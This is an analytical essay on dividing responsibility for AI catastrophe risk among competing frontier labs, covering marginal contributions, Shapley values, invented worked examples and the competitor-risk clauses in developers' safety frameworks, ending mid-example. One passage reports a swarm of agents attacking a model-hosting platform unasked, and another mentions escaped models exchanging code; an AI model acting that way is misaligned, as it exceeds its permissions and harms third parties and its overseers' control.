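# Apportioning responsibility for AI risk among racing developers

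## Racing developers, shared risk and the meaning of a share

Apportioning responsibility for AI risk means working out how far each company is responsible for a danger that several create together. The companies are the frontier developers, or labs, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Some of their leaders think such models could lead to a catastrophe, for instance if people lost control of a system or someone used one to make a biological weapon. Because several labs are building these models, each aware of the others' work, it is hard to say how much any one of them has added to the danger. The available methods give different answers, sometimes even on whether a given lab has made things worse.

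Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a company run as he intended could make AI less dangerous overall than it would have been without that company. His claim rests on the premise that powerful AI may be coming whatever Anthropic does. If so, Anthropic argues in *Claude's Constitution*, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to others. Anthropic does not speak of shares, but its argument can easily be restated in those terms. If the careful lab left, others would build much the same systems, so its departure would remove no danger and would add some if the others were less careful. On this reasoning, the lab's share of the danger is zero or negative.

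The rivals can use most of this argument too. A lab is replaceable if total risk, the probability of an AI catastrophe with all the actual labs present, would stay about the same without it because others would do what it does. If every lab is replaceable, each can truthfully put its own share at zero, and no lab is held responsible for a danger they create together. Philosophers call an outcome with more than one sufficient cause overdetermined. "Share" may have been the wrong word for what the careful lab measured.

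### The frontier and the race

In late November 2026 a handful of American companies led the field. Tom's Hardware, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reported scores on an index that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, followed by models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Anthropic's lead was smaller than these scores suggest. The newsletter writer thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads only at its maximum setting, and that one step down the leading models tie at 62.

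Measured in time, the gaps are also small. US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to a passage of Amodei's November essay that StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduced on the forum LessWrong. New models arrive quickly as well. The Hindi daily Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counted twelve from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 from the same four companies since January. (The count includes light models for everyday work along with the flagships.)

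Labs that are close to one another are in a race only if each gains by being early and loses time or resources by being careful. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), then working at OpenAI, describe both conditions in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Being careful means testing a system during development, studying its likely effects on society before release, and being willing to delay or abandon it. This takes money and months that a less careful rival can spend on going faster. Being early can bring a company scarce chips, data and staff, and customers who find it costly to switch. They acknowledge that being early may not be an advantage, because latecomers can copy the front-runner's research and learn from its mistakes. If that outweighs the gain from being first, speed is worth less and there is less pressure on safety.

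The small gaps between developers in 2026 could mean that being first brings no lasting advantage, because everyone catches up. They could also mean that the race has no finish line, so a lab must keep hurrying just to stay level. Askell and colleagues thought this kind of race quite possible, and thought that the front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows.

The sacrifices labs make for caution are some evidence that being early matters to them. The blog Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic likely lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. It also quotes the risk factors in the filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing, where the company warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Companies have reasons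 to talk up their sacrifices, and Tech Trenches is scornful of a later six-week delay whose original start date nobody outside Anthropic saw. The filing deserves more trust, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

Competition among AI developers can raise risk without anyone intending it. An additional competitor makes every lab hurry, and the resulting rise in risk is called the haste effect. It appears in formal models of AI races, including one that UChicago Harris (2026) summarised, in which each firm moves resources from safety to speed as more firms enter. The effect can occur even if the newcomer is careful. It is the core of a complaint thezvi makes against Anthropic in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that the company induces others to race by racing itself.

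### How several labs could make one catastrophe

If one company's system causes a disaster, the disaster is not that company's alone, because the haste effect means its rivals helped determine how long it spent on testing. Anthropic similarly argues in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers, and that if a careful one paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

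The labs also work in similar ways. In a January 2026 essay, which thezvi quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei observed that AI systems across the industry share methods of training and alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend), and that these methods may fail in a correlated way. A flaw in a shared method is therefore not one company's mistake alone, and it may appear in several companies' systems at about the same time, or in one company's system first and the others' soon after.

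Something like the second pattern may already have occurred on a small scale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) discussed an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He thought it was a mistake to treat this as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. This view is convenient for him, since he runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. If he is right, though, luck partly determines which lab has the worst accident, and a lab that has not yet had a serious one may be running nearly the same risk.

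Some dangers involve no single failed system. Askell and her co-authors use the term "structural risks" for the broader effects of AI on society and its institutions, including job losses and military conflict. For harms of this sort, it may be impossible even in principle to identify one company whose product caused the harm.

In each of these cases, the probability of catastrophe depends on the combined actions of several labs. Their responsibility can still be unequal, since a lab that cuts corners in a careful industry has surely contributed more to the risk than the others. But the catastrophe alone does not determine each lab's share, so any division of responsibility needs a rule.

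### Three senses of responsibility

Discussions of responsibility for AI risk often confuse several meanings of the word. Causal responsibility is how much an agent's conduct contributed to an outcome, regardless of fault. Blameworthiness is how much blame the agent deserves, given what it knew, intended and could have done instead. Liability is a legal or financial obligation to pay for a harm or bear a penalty for it.

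Causal responsibility and blame can easily differ. Suppose two labs release equally dangerous systems and raise the probability of catastrophe by the same amount. One lab ran the best tests anyone knew of, and they missed the fault. The other found the fault and hid the result. Hardly anyone would blame them equally. A lab can also deserve blame for hiding a dangerous test result even if it adds nothing to total risk because a rival has already released something worse.

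Liability depends on still other considerations. Askell and colleagues describe product liability law as a means to inform consumers, make companies invest more in safety and compensate people injured by unsafe products. A rule can serve those purposes well without matching either blame or contribution to risk. Askell and colleagues also mention no-fault schemes such as mandatory insurance, which pay injured people without requiring proof that anyone was at fault. Their example of a safety failure is a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a part that could lengthen the stopping distance. Faulty brakes endanger pedestrians who never bought the car, and a maker that does not bear the cost of their injuries has too little reason to prevent them. That can justify making the maker pay even if nobody has measured how much the brakes and the driver each contributed to a given accident.

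The methods that follow (marginal contribution, average share and Shapley value) measure only causal responsibility, and they do so by dividing up the probability of a catastrophe before one has happened. A lab can therefore have a share in total risk without ever harming anyone, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely has imposed a risk on others but injured no one. Blame also depends on what the lab knew and whether it had a real option to leave the race or run it differently. Liability requires a legal rule, a reason for having that rule, and a way for a court or regulator to estimate the numbers. These further steps may well succeed, but a causal share of zero does not by itself show that a lab is blameless or should owe nothing.

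### Three invented labs

In an invented example, three labs, A, B and C, are racing. The chance of catastrophe is 30% if A or B wins and 10% if C, the careful lab, wins. Whichever labs are in the race are equally likely to win, and each lab beyond the first adds 5 percentage points to the risk through haste. The numbers are not estimates for real companies, and C's 10% is not a guess about Anthropic.

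The next step is to ask how high the risk would be with only some of the labs in existence. A coalition, written S, is any subset of the labs. The word comes from game theory and implies no agreement among the members. The risk function v(S) is the probability of catastrophe if only the labs in S existed:

v(S) = (average of the chances of the labs in S) + 5 × (number of labs in S − 1)

With no labs at all the formula does not apply, and the risk is zero. The table gives all eight cases, in per cent.

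| Labs present (S) | Average chance if one of them wins | Added by haste | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 0 |
| A | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| B | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A, B | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| A, C | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| B, C | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| A, B, C | 23.3 | 10 | 33.3 |

In the bottom row, each of the three labs wins one time in three, so the winner's own chance of catastrophe averages 23.3 percent (the mean of 30, 30 and 10). Each of the two labs beyond the first adds 5 points. Because all the labs are present, the sum, 33.3 percent, is the total risk.

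The three single-lab rows add up to 70, more than twice the total risk, so a lab's share cannot simply be the risk it would pose by itself. The sum is too large because only one lab can win. Each newcomer takes some of the others' chances of winning, and when a lab leaves, the others take those chances back, so the example already includes replacement. It also includes 10 points of risk from haste that no lab would produce alone.

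The example leaves out a lot. It has a finish line, which the real contest may lack. The haste effect is always 5 points, whoever the newcomer is and however close the race. C does not set an example that makes A or B more careful, though influencing other developers in this way is a large part of what Anthropic hopes to achieve. The most artificial feature is probably that the whole table is known. Only the bottom row describes the actual industry, and people disagree widely even about its value. The other rows describe industries that never existed, which someone has to imagine before using any of the methods.

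We can ask three different questions about a lab in the table, such as C. The first is how much the risk would change without C. The answer is C's marginal contribution, which is the total risk minus the risk with C absent and every other lab still present (the bottom row minus the row for A and B). The second is what portion of the total risk belongs to C. The answer is C's average share, found by dividing the 33.3 points among the labs, either equally or in proportion to some measure such as size.

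What a lab adds depends on which labs entered before it. A adds 30 points to an empty field but only 5 to a field that already contains B. A lab's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the labs could have entered, and three labs have six possible orders.

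## The marginal account: what changes if one lab is absent

In terms of the risk function, with N for the full set of labs, the marginal contribution of a lab i is

v(N) − v(N without i)

In the invented example, the risk with all three labs, v(N), is 33.3%. Without A, the risk would be 25%, so A's marginal contribution is 8.3 percentage points. B is identical to A and also contributes 8.3 points. Without C, the risk would rise to 35%, so C's contribution is minus 1.7 points, meaning that its presence makes the race slightly safer.

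C's figure is the small difference between two larger effects. C's entry hurries the other labs, which adds 5 points, but it also takes a third of the chance of winning from labs three times as dangerous as C, which removes 6.7. If each extra lab added 7 points through haste, C's contribution would be plus 0.3, so its entry would increase the risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a formal model of the race and reaches a similarly conditional result, that entry by a cautious public developer can improve welfare, but only in some environments.

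### Why the contributions do not add up to the total

The three contributions add up to 15 points, less than half of the total risk of 33.3. No lab could remove the other 18.3 points by leaving on its own.

To see where they went, it helps to split the total into the winner's own danger, which averages 23.3 points, and the 10 points from haste. When a lab leaves, some other lab still wins. Without A the average danger of the winner falls from 23.3 to 20, so A adds 3.3 points to it, and so does B. Without C it rises to 30, so C adds minus 6.7. These three numbers sum to zero, and they would do so whatever dangers we had given the labs. If some lab is certain to win and all n labs are equally likely to, lab i's contribution to the winner's danger is

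(danger of i − average danger) / (n − 1)

and distances from an average always cancel out. Three labs that each carried a 90% chance of catastrophe would each contribute nothing to the winner's danger.

The marginal account overcounts haste. Removing any one of the three labs would cut the risk from haste by 5 points, so the account attributes 15 points to them together. The total is only 10, because a lab with no rivals has nobody to hurry it. The account also misses all 23.3 points of the winner's danger, and subtracting the 5 extra points of haste leaves the gap of 18.3.

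The cancelling depends on the assumption that only the winner's safety matters. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman made the same assumption in a 2016 model. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises it, the winning firm has a safety level between 0, where disaster is certain, and 1, where it is impossible. If the losing labs' systems could also cause a catastrophe, a lab's departure would remove some of the danger, and the contributions would usually add up to more of the total.

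Another way to find the missing points is to remove the labs one at a time. If A leaves first, the risk falls by 8.3 points, to 25%. B's exit then lowers it by 15 points, to 10%, and C's exit removes the last 10, for a total of 33.3. The marginal account counts only 8.3 points for B because it measures the effect of B leaving while A is still there. For the same reason, adding the contributions of A and B gives 16.7 points, although their joint exit would lower the risk by 23.3.

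Contributions can also add up to more than the whole. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe when the labs race, a figure taken from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project and not an estimate, and finds that a common limit on research would reduce it to about 6%. Two forces drive the race: the commercial prize for arriving early, and the fact that each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. Removing the prize alone closes 91% of the gap between 75% and 6%, and removing the other force alone closes 61%. These add up to 152% because racing at full speed needs both forces, so each gets credit for most of the effect. In the invented example, by contrast,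 each lab gets too little credit because the labs can stand in for one another.

### Three meanings of "absent"

The figures so far for A, B and C are for the case where the lab disappears and nothing replaces it. But if A closed, its investors might fund a new company and its engineers might join it. If that company were as careless as A, the risk would still be 33.3%, so A's contribution would be zero. If a successor with a 30% danger replaced C, all three labs would be at 30%, and with 10 points of haste the risk would be 40%, so C's contribution would be minus 6.7 points. Haste doesn't affect these contributions because the race has three labs either way.

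A third baseline keeps the lab in the race but assumes it takes due care. In the example, that means cutting A's danger to C's 10%. The winner's danger would then average 16.7 points and the total risk would be 26.7%, so A's contribution is 6.7 points. C already takes due care, so it contributes nothing.

| Lab | It vanishes | A 30% lab replaces it | It stays and takes due care |
|---|---|---|---|
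| A | 8.3 | 0 | 6.7 |
| B | 8.3 | 0 | 6.7 |
| C | −1.7 | −6.7 | 0 |
| Sum | 15 | −6.7 | 13.3 |

Every lab looks best in the middle column, which is some reason to be suspicious when a company says that others would take its place. The claim may still be true, or partly true. For example, if there were an even chance that a careless successor would appear, A's contribution would be 4.2 points and C's would be minus 4.2.

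The due-care baseline holds the number of labs fixed, so it leaves out both the haste C caused by entering and the benefit of C reducing A's and B's chances of winning. It can be used to judge how a lab behaves once it is in the race, but not whether the lab should have joined. Someone also has to set the standard of care. If that standard were a danger of 5%, C would fall short of it and contribute 1.7 points.

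Supposing that a lab vanishes leaves open what happens to its chips, data and staff. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's total resources fixed, so a departing lab's share would pass to the others. In Gan's model, each lab brings its own computing power and would take it away if it left. A real company's exit would probably fall somewhere between the two, because engineers can change jobs within weeks, but a data centre that nobody has built yet may never be built.

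Rivals may also react, which A, B and C do not. Gan considers three labs, one of which limits the share of its computing power spent on capability research to what a common limit would impose on all three, a level that almost stops such research. The other two slow down, but only from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is about 27% of what the common limit achieves, so even three times one lab's effect would be less than the effect of all three acting together.

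### Three developers at 80%

The gap between one lab's contribution and the total can be much wider than in the invented example. David Scott Krueger, who writes the newsletter The Real AI, attacked the use of marginal risk to justify dangerous projects in a post called *marginal risk is bs*. One of his arguments was that there are between three and ten frontier developers, so "naively" the risk that one of them adds should be only three to ten times smaller than the total, which is still far too much if the total is a serious chance of human extinction.

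A commenter on LessWrong replied with a counterexample. Suppose there are three developers, and each independently has an 80% chance of building a system capable of killing everyone. Each has only a 10% chance of having aligned its system well enough by then. Whichever gets there first settles the matter, because a well-aligned system would stop the dangerous ones that might follow. Catastrophe then happens if at least one developer gets there and the first to do so has failed at alignment. With n developers the probability is

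0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

where 0.2ⁿ is the chance that none of them gets there.

| Developers | Chance that at least one gets there | Chance of catastrophe | Points added by the last one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 |

The third developer adds 2.88 of the total 89.28 points, or about one part in 31. Krueger's rule of thumb would have assigned it a third. Each further developer adds a fifth of what the previous one added, so with ten developers, the last would add less than a millionth of the total.

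On the marginal account, each of the three developers is responsible for 2.88 points of risk, including the first, even though most of the danger (72 points) arrived with it. The developers are identical, so if any one of them left now, two would remain and the risk would fall by the same 2.88 points. The three contributions sum to 8.64 points, which leaves more than 80 points of risk assigned to no developer.

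Krueger accepted that his analysis had been too naive and added a footnote to the post. If two systems go rogue and either would have killed everyone, the second makes no difference, which he compared to "drawing two aces when you only need one to win". He also pointed out that the rule of thumb works better when the risk is small. If each developer in the commenter's example had a 1% chance of reaching the dangerous level instead of 80%, the total risk would be 2.67% and the third developer would add 0.88 percentage points, almost exactly a third. This is because two developers would be unlikely to both cause a catastrophe.

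His other correction was that the developers share technology, which he thought makes their outcomes more like a single coin flip than separate ones. In the commenter's example, this lowers the marginal figure further. If the three developers either all reach the dangerous level or all fail to, the chance of catastrophe is 72% whether there are three of them or one, so each has a marginal contribution of zero.

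Krueger also mentioned the haste effect, which the commenter's calculation leaves out. If the third developer's arrival made everyone hurry, and the chance of success at alignment fell from 10% to 5%, the risk would be 94.24%. The third developer would then have added 7.84 percentage points, nearly three times as much as without the haste effect.

The most important disagreement was about whether to hold the other developers' choices fixed. The commenter conceded that the calculation ignores possible coordination among the developers. Krueger answered that if a single project were this dangerous, its own developer would probably not want to start it, since hardly anyone would choose to run an 80% risk of extinction. The developers would then be in a stag hunt, where each does best by holding back if the others do too. (In a prisoner's dilemma, each gains by going ahead whatever the others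 do.) The figure of 2.88 points is what one developer adds to the risk if the other two go ahead regardless, but in a stag hunt they may be going ahead only because they expect everyone else to.

### What a marginal figure is good for

The marginal account's strength is that it describes something that could happen. If A's directors can close the company and nobody would replace it, closing it lowers the risk by 8.3 points. Dividing the total risk equally would give each lab 11.1 points, but if C's directors closed C to get rid of its 11.1, the risk would go up by 1.7. Anyone with a single decision to make and good reason to think the other labs will carry on as before should want the marginal figure.

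The same feature makes a lab's figure depend on how other labs behave. Suppose B became twice as dangerous, with a 60% chance of catastrophe, while A changed nothing. The total risk would rise to 43.3%, and without A it would be 40%, so A's contribution would fall from 8.3 points to 3.3. If B instead became as careful as C, A's contribution would rise to 11.7 points. These figures correctly describe what A's departure would change, but they are an odd measure of how dangerously A behaves.

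A small error in predicting how the other labs would respond can also reverse the result. In Gan's model, when one of three labs holds back slightly, its rivals slow down if the commercial prize is more than three times what each company keeps even if it loses, and speed up if the prize is smaller than that. Gan's main case is exactly on the boundary. Outsiders could hardly measure this ratio for real companies well enough to tell which side of the boundary they are on.

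### Thresholds

Threshold effects cause a different difficulty, which Côté and Steuwer (2022) discuss in connection with charity in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*. They object to "myopic marginalism", the shortcut of working out what past donations achieved per dollar and assuming that the next dollar will achieve about the same. The shortcut is sound for insecticide-treated bednets, where one more net does about as much good as the last, but it fails when benefits are "lumpy", so that nothing happens until an effort reaches a certain size.

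In Côté and Steuwer's simplest example, a farmer wants to move a rock that takes two people to lift. The first worker achieves nothing, so a farmer who judged the next worker by that result would never hire anyone. They think many oppressive customs work this way. Footbinding in China lasted for a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. The first families to stop were worse off for it, while the family that tipped the balance produced, by marginal reckoning, the whole benefit. Côté and Steuwer describe such customs as a close variant of the stag hunt, the game to which Krueger compared the AI race.

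Côté and Steuwer do not reject marginal thinking altogether. The marginal effect of the family that tipped the balance is well defined, but donors cannot know in advance where the tipping point lies, and they cannot learn it from past returns. Côté and Steuwer say that the Shapley value would in principle give accurate estimates, but that calculating it requires knowing what many hypothetical groups would achieve, which is far more information than donors ever have. They conclude that comparisons between charities are bound to be incomplete, and that it is permissible to give either to a charity with proven, steady effects or to one that is trying to push a custom past its tipping point. They still think that some charities do too little good to be worth a donation.

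Applied to AI labs, the criticism counts against inferring the effect of several departures from the effect of one. That inference fails badly in Gan's model, where the risk is 81% with either five or four labs, 75% with three and 53% with two. Each of five labs has a marginal contribution of about zero, because with four or more labs in the race each already spends as much of its computing power on research as the model allows. If a regulator closed one of the five and could measure the result, they would see no improvement and might conclude that closing more labs was pointless. But closing a second would cut the risk by 6 percentage points, and closing a third would cut it by another 22. The marginal contribution of zero would be correct for the first closure, but it wouldn't predict the effect of the next. It also depends on Gan's assumption that, at a given pace, the industry is equally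 dangerous however many labs it has. If each lab added its own fixed amount of danger, even the fifth would increase the risk.

Côté and Steuwer allow that even unreliable estimates may reliably favour some options over others. This holds in the invented example, where A's contribution ranges from 0 to 8.3 points depending on the baseline, and C's from minus 6.7 to 0. A's contribution exceeds C's by at least 6.7 points on every baseline.

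## Marginal risk in developers' own safety policies

Several AI companies have written a form of the marginal account into their safety frameworks, the rules they set for themselves. Each framework lists the dangerous abilities the company tests its models for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards it will put in place before it trains or releases a model that has them. Some frameworks allow the company to weaken its safeguards if a rival has released a comparable model with weaker ones, on the ground that the danger already exists and stricter safeguards no longer remove much of it.

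Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) studied these clauses in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a framework. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. Williams and colleagues accept the use of marginal risk in general, because a difference in risk is easier to estimate than an absolute level, but they object to using a competitor as the baseline, which is rare in other industries. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

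### What the clauses permit

Anthropic's first framework, of September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Version 2.0, of October 2024, went further by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. The stated reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

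The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, released in April 2025, added a section headed "Marginal risk". It justifies lowering safeguards on the ground that a rival's poorly guarded system would "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that such a system exists and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) took this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does cover models at the Critical level, the framework's highest, but it allows OpenAI only to reduce their safeguards, not to remove them.

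Rivals' models can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When OpenAI's internal reviewers judge whether the safeguards for any new model are sufficient, they consider, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI does not attach the three conditions to this step, so a rival's careless release could make OpenAI's existing safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI announcing anything.

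Meta's February 2025 framework came closest to a pure marginal test, placing a model at the critical level only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two equally dangerous models were released on the same day, neither would be classed as critical, because the scenario could occur with the other. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applies the test in practice. Microsoft and Amazon compare a new model with the tools people already have. Microsoft counts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, among those tools.

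### The frameworks in 2026

Anthropic replaced its framework with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Until then, apart from the clause just described, it had committed not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for dropping that commitment. First, its tests often left it unclear whether a model had passed a threshold, which weakened its case for action by governments and other companies. Second, governments had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for more capable models alone. Its example was the strictest security standard described by the think tank RAND, which calls that standard "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined future safeguards so loosely that it would easily comply, but it thought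 this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Anthropic's safety policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, also defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that Anthropic's own systems' risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Calling those risks unavoidable is a large assumption, because if every lab reasoned this way, each would count every other lab's risks as unavoidable, but not its own.

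If Anthropic finds that the risk from AI across the industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, its safety policy requires it to explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how much the comparison affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the justification, the decision needs approval from the chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also receives the company's risk reports.

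thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, nevertheless saw a large retreat. Under the old clause a rival had to have passed the threshold, or be about to, and Anthropic's added risk had to be small. He argued that Anthropic was now willing to cross thresholds before anyone else, even if the added risk was not small, unless other developers had explicitly committed themselves to holding back. The new policy does contain one limit on this. If Anthropic is about to build a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. With the leading labs so close together, that evidence will probably be scarce. (Anthropic's other main promise to delay depends on its competitors being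 careful too.) The company remains free to pause in any other circumstances, as Anthropic made explicit in April 2026, but a freedom to pause is a good deal less than a commitment.

OpenAI's clause of April 2025 appears to have stayed in place through most of 2026. In May, when it published a separate document on its legal obligations, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. In August it said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and linked to the 2025 update of the framework. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to revise the framework again before any of its models reached that level.

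In version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, of February 2025, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the whole framework might depend on whether others adopted similar rules. It removed that sentence in version 3.0, of September 2025, but kept a narrower one saying it might adjust a model's security if the model's abilities were not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models "that have weaker security applied". The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the update but criticised its continued reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability. This weakness matters a great deal for competitor clauses, because the company that would save money by invoking one also decides whether it applies.

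### What a lab would have to know

Williams and colleagues describe three steps for using such a clause. The lab must establish that the rival's model has crossed a danger threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise total risk. The frameworks do not explain how the companies would establish any of this.

Labs have trouble judging the abilities even of their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. By 2026 its models were passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests were no longer strong evidence that the risk was low, but they weren't strong evidence that it was high either. Longer laboratory trials were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time they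 finished. A lab knows even less about a rival's model. It may have only the rival's published scores, which were obtained by different methods and which the rival has a strong incentive to inflate.

A common measure would help, and OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that different labs' perplexity values are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

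Uncertainty also calls for opposite assumptions about a lab's own model and a rival's. It is cautious for a lab to assume that its own model is dangerous, but making the same assumption about a rival's model allows the lab to lower its safeguards.

The rival's safeguards are harder still to see. Companies keep some of them secret for commercial or security reasons, and outside testers may not detect measures that a company applied before release. Two companies can also use different techniques and achieve equal protection, so a missing technique proves little. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well their own safeguards work, and that bias and competitive pressure may lead them to overrate these and underrate everyone else's. (Companies have sometimes collaborated on evaluations, which could help.)

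OpenAI has come close to admitting that it cannot verify its rivals' safeguards. It says that it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in 2026, at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. Yet its own marginal-risk clause requires it to confirm rigorously that a rival lacks "comparable safeguards". If OpenAI could not find this out when deciding on a pause that would set it back, it is hard to see how it could do so when the answer would let it save money.

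OpenAI refers to a "meaningful" increase in total risk and Anthropic's old clause to a "small" one, but neither company gave a number. Even with a number, the effect on total risk would depend on the kind of harm.

### When total risk stays level

The clauses make most sense for deliberate misuse. Suppose a terrorist wants help with a biological weapon and can choose between two equally capable models, one well guarded and one not. If he would use the unguarded model anyway, weakening the other model's safeguards doesn't help him. Total risk then depends only on the weakest safeguards in the industry, and a lab with stronger ones can lower them to that level without increasing the risk.

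This reasoning holds only if the terrorist knows about the unguarded model, can switch to it easily, and would gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues think that the first two conditions are questionable and the last unlikely. He may have heard only of the famous model, in which case making it less safe would help him more than a better but obscure alternative would. Running a downloaded model may take computing power and skills he does not have. And models have different strengths, so two together may help him more than either alone.

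For accidents, the number of people exposed matters. Williams and colleagues give the examples of bad health advice and of models that worsen a user's mental illness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without safeguards seriously harms one user in every million. A rival's model without safeguards has 10 million users, so it harms 10 people. If a lab with 40 million users drops its own safeguards to match, it harms 40 more. The lab could truthfully say that its model was no more dangerous than the rival's, but the total number of people harmed would have risen fivefold, from 10 to 50.

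The risks of different developers losing control of their models are also likely to add up, since small independent risks seldom coincide. Williams and colleagues point out that escaped models might make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

In his attack on marginal risk, Krueger imagined a laboratory that altered viruses so carelessly that it had a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. He asked whether its conduct would become acceptable if it learned of another laboratory just as careless, and answered that it obviously would not. But marginal reasoning leads to the same conclusion, because the risks add up, and the laboratory still adds almost a full percentage point to the monthly chance of a pandemic. The excuse that others are doing the same has some force only where one source of danger can substitute for another. Williams and colleagues note that if several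 laboratories already work with a virus, the added risk from one more may be fairly low. They also note that such laboratories are strictly regulated, unlike frontier AI developers.

The case for these clauses is probably strongest for theft. If anyone can download a model as capable as a lab's own, a thief gains little by stealing the lab's copy, and expensive protection of it adds little safety. Google DeepMind's September 2025 clause is of this kind. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also appears to let companies compare their models with open ones when assessing security risks. It is less clear whether they may do the same for safety risks.

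Even when a lab uses a marginal risk clause correctly, it changes what other labs may do. Williams and colleagues worry that if a single developer abandons safeguards, others could quickly lower theirs to avoid a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival is some defence, since two labs that both kept such a promise could never undercut each other. But the promise does not bind the careless developer who starts the decline. If that developer's protection fell from 60 to 30 on a 100-point scale, a lab at 61 could drop to 31 and still keep its promise.

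### Baselines before and after AI

Risk can also rise without any lab lowering its standards, if each lab compares its new model with the models already on the market. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* defines a pre-AI baseline as a world without modern AI systems, for instance one with only the technology of 2023, and a post-AI baseline as one that includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper finds that developers don't consistently state which baseline they use, and warns that under a post-AI baseline each model can look safe while their combined risk becomes unacceptable.

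The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the six companies with competitor clauses, calls this "risk creep". Suppose the invented labs A, B and C take turns to release models, each a little more capable than the last. All three permit any release that raises the chance of catastrophe by no more than 1 percentage point above its current level. The chance is 2% before the first release. (These numbers are separate from the earlier table.)

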